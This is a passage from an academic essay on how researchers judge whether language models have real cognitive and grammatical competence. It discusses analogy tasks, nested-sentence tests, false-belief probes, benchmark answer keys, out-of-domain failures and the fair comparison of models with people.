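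The code found positions but did not state the rule, so Webb and colleagues can reasonably argue that GPT-4 supplied the analogy itself. However, their experiment changed more than GPT-4's ability to count. When GPT-4 could not use code, they told it to give only the answer. With code, it received no such instruction and typically wrote out a long chain of reasoning. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, the experiment eased a task demand and a limit on computation at the same time. A third condition, with written reasoning but no code, would have shown how much each contributed.

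Lewis and Mitchell also have evidence against the counting explanation. They asked the models to name the letter before or after a given letter in each fictional alphabet, and the models were generally accurate. In the simplest problems, the solver has to notice that the last letter moved one step and then move another letter one step. A model that can find the next letter has the main skill these problems require, so trouble finding positions cannot easily explain all of its errors. It might still fail to combine these steps when it has to answer immediately.

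Another of their tests used grids of digits, so trouble counting letters cannot explain the result. Moving the blank from the last cell to a random one lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 81 to 48 per cent, while people's went from 72 to 77 per cent. In a separate check, GPT-4 correctly identified the blank's position in all nine trials. Hu and Levy's results suggest another possible explanation for the drop, which Lewis and Mitchell did not test. When the blank comes last, the answer is also the natural continuation of the text, so the task is close to ordinary next-word prediction. Otherwise, the model has to consider the grid as a whole and fill in the missing cell.

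Millière and Rathkopf lean towards Webb and colleagues. They point out that people also have to keep track of steps through the alphabet, but can look back at it as they work, which makes the task easier for them. The drop in GPT-4's score is therefore weak evidence that it could not reason by analogy. But this only partly defends the original claim, which concerned models that answered directly, with no examples or tools. Under those conditions, people handled unfamiliar alphabets and the GPT models mostly did not. Lewis and Mitchell did not test written reasoning or models trained for it, so their results support a conclusion only about direct answers.

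### From disputes to guidelines and textbooks

Ying, Collins and colleagues cite Firestone's article in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), which gives general advice about testing AI. They group it with work by Lampinen, by Hu and Levy, and by Hu and Frank on the difficulties of comparing people with machines. They recommend using data from real people, preserving the spread of human answers, recording how confident individuals are, basing tasks on cognitive theory, and making the tasks rich and realistic.

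They also found that a benchmark's official answers can cause misleading failures. They gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks, and on average people agreed with the official answer only 69.7 per cent of the time. One benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average, so a model that gave the typical human response would be marked wrong.

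Ying and colleagues recommend rich tasks that combine language, planning and social understanding, as everyday life does. This conflicts somewhat with Hu and Frank's approach. Rich tasks may predict everyday behaviour better, but when a model fails one, it is harder to tell which ability it lacked.

The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, applies Firestone's argument to false-belief tests. In these tests, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and someone else moves it. To predict where the character will look, a child has to understand that the character's belief is now false. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a child may fail because the question is confusingly worded. Similarly, a model without instruction training may be unable to answer in the required format but still show its competence in the probabilities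 it gives to possible endings of the story.

Their evidence comes from *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026), which two of them wrote with a colleague. The study measured these probabilities in 17 open models, using 192 versions of such stories. The results are less clear-cut than the textbook example. Larger models did better when the character's belief was false but worse when the character had seen the move and the belief was true. Ending the story with "thinks the book is in the" instead of "goes to get the book from the" also helped with false beliefs and hurt with true ones.

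Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate "thinks" with being wrong, because people often use the word for beliefs they do not share. They add that this does not rule out real reasoning about beliefs. But a model can give the higher probability to the right location partly because of one verb. With direct measurement, a model does not have to interpret a question, but the wording of the story can still raise its score for reasons unrelated to understanding beliefs.

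## Objections: whether models have a competence apart from their performance

Calling a failure misleading assumes that the model has an ability its answers did not show. The linguist Roni Katzir, whom Hu and Levy cite as holding the opposite view, rejects that assumption. Other critics accept it but point out that successes mislead too. A third objection is that someone determined to defend a model could explain away any failure.

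### Whether more time would help

Katzir made the objection in 2023, in reply to Steven Piantadosi, who had proposed that language models are serious theories of how people know language. When people misread a doubly nested sentence, they can often get it right by rereading it. Their recovery is evidence that they knew the grammar and that something else, such as limited memory, caused the mistake. Katzir holds that language models have no such gap between knowledge and behaviour, so when a model misreads a sentence, its competence is at fault. Katzir accepted that GPT-4 generally handled nested sentences, and so used GPT-3.5 as the example. When asked what the mouse and the cat did in "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang", GPT-3.5 replied that the sentence was too ambiguous to tell. It gave the same answer when Katzir told it to think longer.

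Katzir developed the argument with Imry Ziv, Nur Lan and Emmanuel Chemla in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*. People simply judge "John ate apple the" to be bad, but they respond slowly and make errors with "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". This difficulty grows with each level of nesting and can vary when a pronoun replaces the innermost noun. A limited memory explains these gradual effects, whereas a grammar that banned nesting beyond some depth would not. Ziv and colleagues find no sign of a similar limit in the design or behaviour of language models, so a theory that treats such a model as a model of the human mind leaves the growing difficulty unexplained.

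One reply comes from Hu and Levy, who place a model's competence in its sentence probabilities and its performance in its answers to prompts. They cite Katzir, who asked ChatGPT which of two sentences was better English, as an example of a researcher who relied on prompts. Ziv and colleagues now say that large-scale results from such prompts are hard to interpret. But they do not accept probabilities as a substitute, because a likely sentence can be ungrammatical and an unlikely one grammatical. For example, people produce errors like "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" but hardly ever produce a correct sentence with three levels of nesting. Ziv and colleagues compare the probabilities of matched sentences in their own experiments, but they do not equate a higher probability with grammaticality.

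Some of this mismatch has a simple cause. Long sentences and rare words lower a sentence's probability without making it worse English. Lappin describes a correction that Lau, Clark and Lappin used in 2017:

score = (log *P*<sub>model</sub> − log *P*<sub>words</sub>) / number of words

Here *P*<sub>model</sub> is the probability the model gives to the sentence, and *P*<sub>words</sub> is the probability the sentence would have if each word occurred independently at its usual frequency. Suppose the logs of these probabilities are −30 and −45 for a five-word sentence, and −60 and −90 for a ten-word sentence. The model gives the second sentence a far lower probability, but both score 3. With this correction, a recurrent network's scores correlated at 0.53 with people's acceptability ratings. Two early transformers later reached 0.70 to 0.74 with a different correction. This supports Hu and Levy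 only partly, since people's ratings are themselves performance. Many people reject doubly nested sentences that linguists consider grammatical, so a model could predict the ratings perfectly and still not separate what is ungrammatical from what is merely hard to process.

The effect of reasoning is a more direct reply, because it concerns the recovery that Katzir said models lacked. Amouyal and colleagues compared 13 models with reasoning switched on and off, or at high and low settings for OpenAI's models. On doubly nested sentences, seven gained at least 13 points. DeepSeek-7B improved most, but the smaller Qwen-1.7B and Qwen-4B gained 35 and 33 points. GPT-5 and o3 had almost no room to improve, and only Qwen-0.6B got much worse. Katzir's own test with GPT-3.5 was weak by comparison, because the model did not write out an analysis of the sentence when told to think longer, so it did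 little extra work on the problem.

A model that reasons at length may not be the system Katzir described. Each Qwen model has the same parameters with reasoning on or off, which suggests that the extra steps draw on something already in the network. However, its developers trained it to use such steps, and whatever it writes becomes part of its input, so Katzir could reply that the network and its notes together form a different system with greater competence. Millière and Rathkopf compare the notes to pen and paper, which help a student solve a problem too hard to do mentally but don't supply the mathematics. The comparison seems right to me for nested sentences, since the notes contain only what the model itself can work out from the sentence. It would be less convincing if the model had used a separate grammar program.

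The explanatory part of the objection is harder to answer. Models' performance does decline gradually as levels of nesting are added, as Madhusudan and colleagues found. Amouyal and colleagues also tested models on pairs such as "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain" and "The banker that you praised climbed the mountain". People find the version with the pronoun easier. Across the study's seven kinds of sentence, models of middling strength generally did worse on the harder version, as people do. Weak models did badly on both versions, and strong models did well on both.

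But a similar pattern in models may have a different cause. Madhusudan and colleagues note that deep nesting is rare in training text, so a model might have learned less about it, which would be a gap in competence. The gains from reasoning suggest that this is not the whole cause. To match the human explanation, researchers would have to separately measure some limit on a model's processing and show that it predicts the depth at which the model starts to fail.

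Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, partly agrees with Katzir. A bad prompt or a mismatched test can hide a model's abilities, but Millière does not consider this directly equivalent to the distinction Chomskyan linguists draw between competence and performance. There are closer equivalents inside the network, which may sometimes encode a grammatical feature wrongly or contain several mechanisms that compete to determine the answer. A model could then have a capacity that its behaviour does not always reflect. Such a model might still be a poor theory of human language, which was Katzir's main point against Piantadosi.

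### Right answers by another route

Some high scores occur because the test questions were in the model's training data. A model may also assemble an answer from similar questions without having seen the exact one, which Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval". *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* lists both possibilities and credits him with the term. If a test resembles the training data closely enough, its scores cannot distinguish approximate retrieval from a more general ability.

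Lappin argues that something like this happens in natural language inference, a test in which a model classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. For example, "Some men are playing a sport" follows from "A soccer game with multiple males playing". Models trained on a collection of such pairs generally match people on new pairs from the same collection. But Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2019) found that BERT, an early transformer, was significantly less accurate on pairs of a different kind. Talman and colleagues (2021) then trained BERT on pairs they had corrupted until the sentences were meaningless and tested it on normal ones, and also did the reverse. Both times, BERT scored far too well for a system that relied on what the sentences meant, so it was probably using superficial clues.

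This is good evidence about BERT. Lappin's wider conclusion, that language models decline significantly outside their training domain, has less support. In a study by Sadat and Caragea (2024), models judged pairs of sentences from computer science journals. The best model, RoBERTa, scored 77.2, compared with 79.8 for non-experts and 89.3 for experts. When the researchers tested it on a branch of computer science that was not in its training data, its score fell by only about 2 per cent, though the change of subject was small. Llama-2 and Mistral, which received prompts instead of special training, did much worse even without a change of subject, but this could be partly due to the prompts.

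Lappin also relies on planning problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of places. Duchnowski and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both textbook versions and everyday rewordings of these problems. Accuracy fell quickly as the number of items grew, and a simple rule that always takes the best next step did at least as well as most of the models. But Lappin reproduces the results for the textbook versions, which show difficulty with larger problems, not with unfamiliar wording. The study also had no human participants. All of these models are old by the standards of 2026, so the results are a poor basis for claims about what current models cannot do.

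Medicine offers a clearer case of a misleading success. Albaqshi and colleagues (2025) gave models quizzes that combined brain scans with written descriptions of patients. Claude 3.5 got 76.8 per cent right and outscored two of three medical experts. It got exactly the same score when the researchers removed the scans, so its original score was a very poor measure of how well it interprets them. For all but one of the other models, removing the scans made no significant difference. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) later reported scores above 90 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini-high with images alone, but they did not rule out that the model had seen the quizzes in training.

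In other cases, a model's method differs from the human one without being a trick. In a study Lappin also describes, Jang and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to rate sentences shown with a relevant picture, an irrelevant picture or none. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at up to 0.89. Earlier studies had found that a preceding text pushes people's ratings towards the middle of the scale. Pictures had almost no such effect on people, but they did affect the models' ratings. Lappin's explanation is that people can set the picture aside, while a model processes it as part of the sentence's context.

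Such a difference matters a great deal for Firestone's question, which was whether machines process information as people do. It matters less if the question is whether a model can judge sentences. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the assumption that any substantial departure from the human method shows that a model's solution lacks generality, however well it performs. They give the example of a model that can add because it has learned a general procedure, though not the one people use. They argue in the preprint that a huge lookup table of memorised sums, by contrast, would not be competent at addition, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table.

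They see mechanistic chauvinism in the view, common among linguists in Chomsky's tradition, that language models lack real syntactic competence because they are statistical predictors of words. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) takes a related position, describing human language as a computational system that works in a fundamentally different way from models, which analyse "flattened" strings of words. But its main claim is that language models do not help to explain human language, and a difference in mechanism is a legitimate argument for that. The argument becomes chauvinistic when someone concludes from the difference alone that a model has no general command of grammar.

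Lappin accepts that models recognise sentence structures far beyond those in their training data, and denies that they merely return what they were trained on. Lappin therefore uses much the same standard as Millière and Rathkopf, which is whether the method works on new cases. For addition, they could test a model on sums too long to have appeared in its training, which a table of memorised answers would fail. Approximate retrieval is harder to detect because it also works on new cases that resemble old ones, so the test has to remove the resemblance, as swapping the verbs did in the nested sentences.

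Even a well-chosen test may not settle whether a model has a general competence. Suppose a model adds ten-digit numbers correctly but fails with thirty digits. It may have a collection of limited tricks, or a general procedure that needs more steps than the test allowed. Lappin would probably take the failure as evidence against a general procedure. Millière and Rathkopf would want to know what caused it, and would look for the procedure inside the network.

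Millière describes one such search, in which Marks and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, matches verbs to their subjects. Fewer than 100 internal components accounted for much of its behaviour. Early layers detected whether the subject was singular or plural, and other components detected the start of an intervening phrase or clause. The network then carried the information about the subject to the end of that phrase or clause, where later layers used it to favour the matching verb. It used largely the same components for simple sentences and for different kinds of interruption. This looks much more like a general method than a store of memorised sentences, although it may not resemble anything in a human brain.

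### When a failure counts as real

After a model fails any test, a defender could insist that something must have impeded the ability being tested. The prompt may have been confusing. If a clearer prompt does not help, the model may have needed more steps, and if those do not help either, another mechanism may have interfered. The published version of Millière and Rathkopf's article defines competence by what a system can do under "fair testing conditions", where the preprint had "ideal conditions". Conditions are fair when the mechanisms behind the ability can operate without impediment from auxiliary factors. But a researcher who does not yet know whether a model has such mechanisms cannot use this definition to decide whether a test was fair.

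This charge is an inference from the definition, not a criticism made in the works discussed here. Millière and Rathkopf anticipate a narrower version, that interference between mechanisms simply shows that a model's competence is fragile. They reply that researchers can isolate the competent mechanism from the process that disrupts it. This is a good reply to doubts about whether the ability exists, but the competence is still fragile for anyone who has to rely on the model's answers.

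Firestone's treatment of the same/different task suggests a way to limit the excuses for models' failures. Firestone excluded particular explanations for the networks' failure one by one, then accepted it as real, without claiming certainty, because "the space of superficial alternative explanations has narrowed considerably".

If critics have to rule out the explanations that others name, it seems fair to require defenders to name them. This requirement is also an inference, since Firestone mainly addresses people who report failures. A defender would have to do more than call the test unfair, by identifying the constraint and predicting which change to the test would let the model succeed. If researchers made that change and the model still failed, the defender would have to drop that explanation.

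DeepSeek-7B shows how this could work. It did well on the control sentences that Amouyal and colleagues used, so trouble understanding the questions does not readily explain its failure on the nested ones. Reasoning raised its score, which supports another proposed explanation, that it needed more steps. If its score had stayed low, and it had also done poorly when its probabilities were measured directly, it would have been reasonable to accept that this model lacked the ability.

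Tests of a model's internal workings can help when its behaviour fits both explanations. According to Millière and Rathkopf, they can in principle show whether a failing model lacks a suitable mechanism or has one that something else suppresses. A convincing test would first identify a mechanism that produces the model's correct answers, then check whether it is also active when the model fails and whether disabling a rival process makes the answer correct. Finding the relevant information somewhere in the network is not enough. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can sometimes decode a feature that contributes little to what the network does, so a model might contain information about whether a subject is singular or plural and never use it to choose a verb. Failure to find a mechanism is also weak evidence that none exists, because the search may have missed it.

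Firestone adds that constraints on a system's input can mislead researchers who study its internals as well as those who study its behaviour. One group examined a network's internal response to adversarial images and concluded that its representations were at odds with human perception. This was literally true, but it did not explain why the representations differed, and Firestone credits behavioural studies with much of the later progress on that question. Firestone therefore recommends using both internal and behavioural evidence.

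Researchers also need to apply the same standard to people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner distinguishes two parts of *anthropofabulation*, the bias Firestone mentioned: researchers tie an ability to the way humans show it, and they overestimate how well humans do. In some comparisons with chimpanzees, for instance, children sat on a familiar caregiver's lap while the chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas. Researchers who assume that human reasoning does not depend on such support will overlook the difference.

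Buckner thinks that critics of neural networks make a similar mistake when they compare how many examples people and networks need. They might count a baby's ten minutes with a new toy as one example. At 10 to 12 images a second, which Buckner gives as the frame rate of human vision, those ten minutes provide 6,000 to 7,200 views, and the brain may replay them many times during sleep. Correcting the count in this way makes much less difference for language. If children hear about 30,000 words a day, as Ziv and colleagues assume, the training text of Llama-3.2-3B corresponds to some 820,000 years of listening. Replay would have to multiply a ten-year-old's experience about 80,000 times to match that. Overestimating people can explain some of the reported differences between people and networks, but probably not the difference in how much language they are exposed to.

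Millière applies the concept of anthropofabulation to tests of grammar. Researchers may expect near-perfect accuracy from a model before they credit it with competence, while dismissing people's errors as failures of performance. Nobody concluded from the Italian students' poor scores on nested sentences that they did not know Italian grammar. Millière describes two ways to treat models and people consistently. If a model's internal processes sometimes interfere with a competence it has, researchers should discount some of its errors too. If human competence is closer to human performance than Chomsky's tradition supposes, people's errors under matched conditions should count against them.

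Katzir treats people and models differently because people often correct their mistakes when they get another chance. This reason is principled, and it fit GPT-3.5's behaviour in Katzir's example, but it does not justify treating people differently from a model that also corrects its mistakes when it has room to reason.
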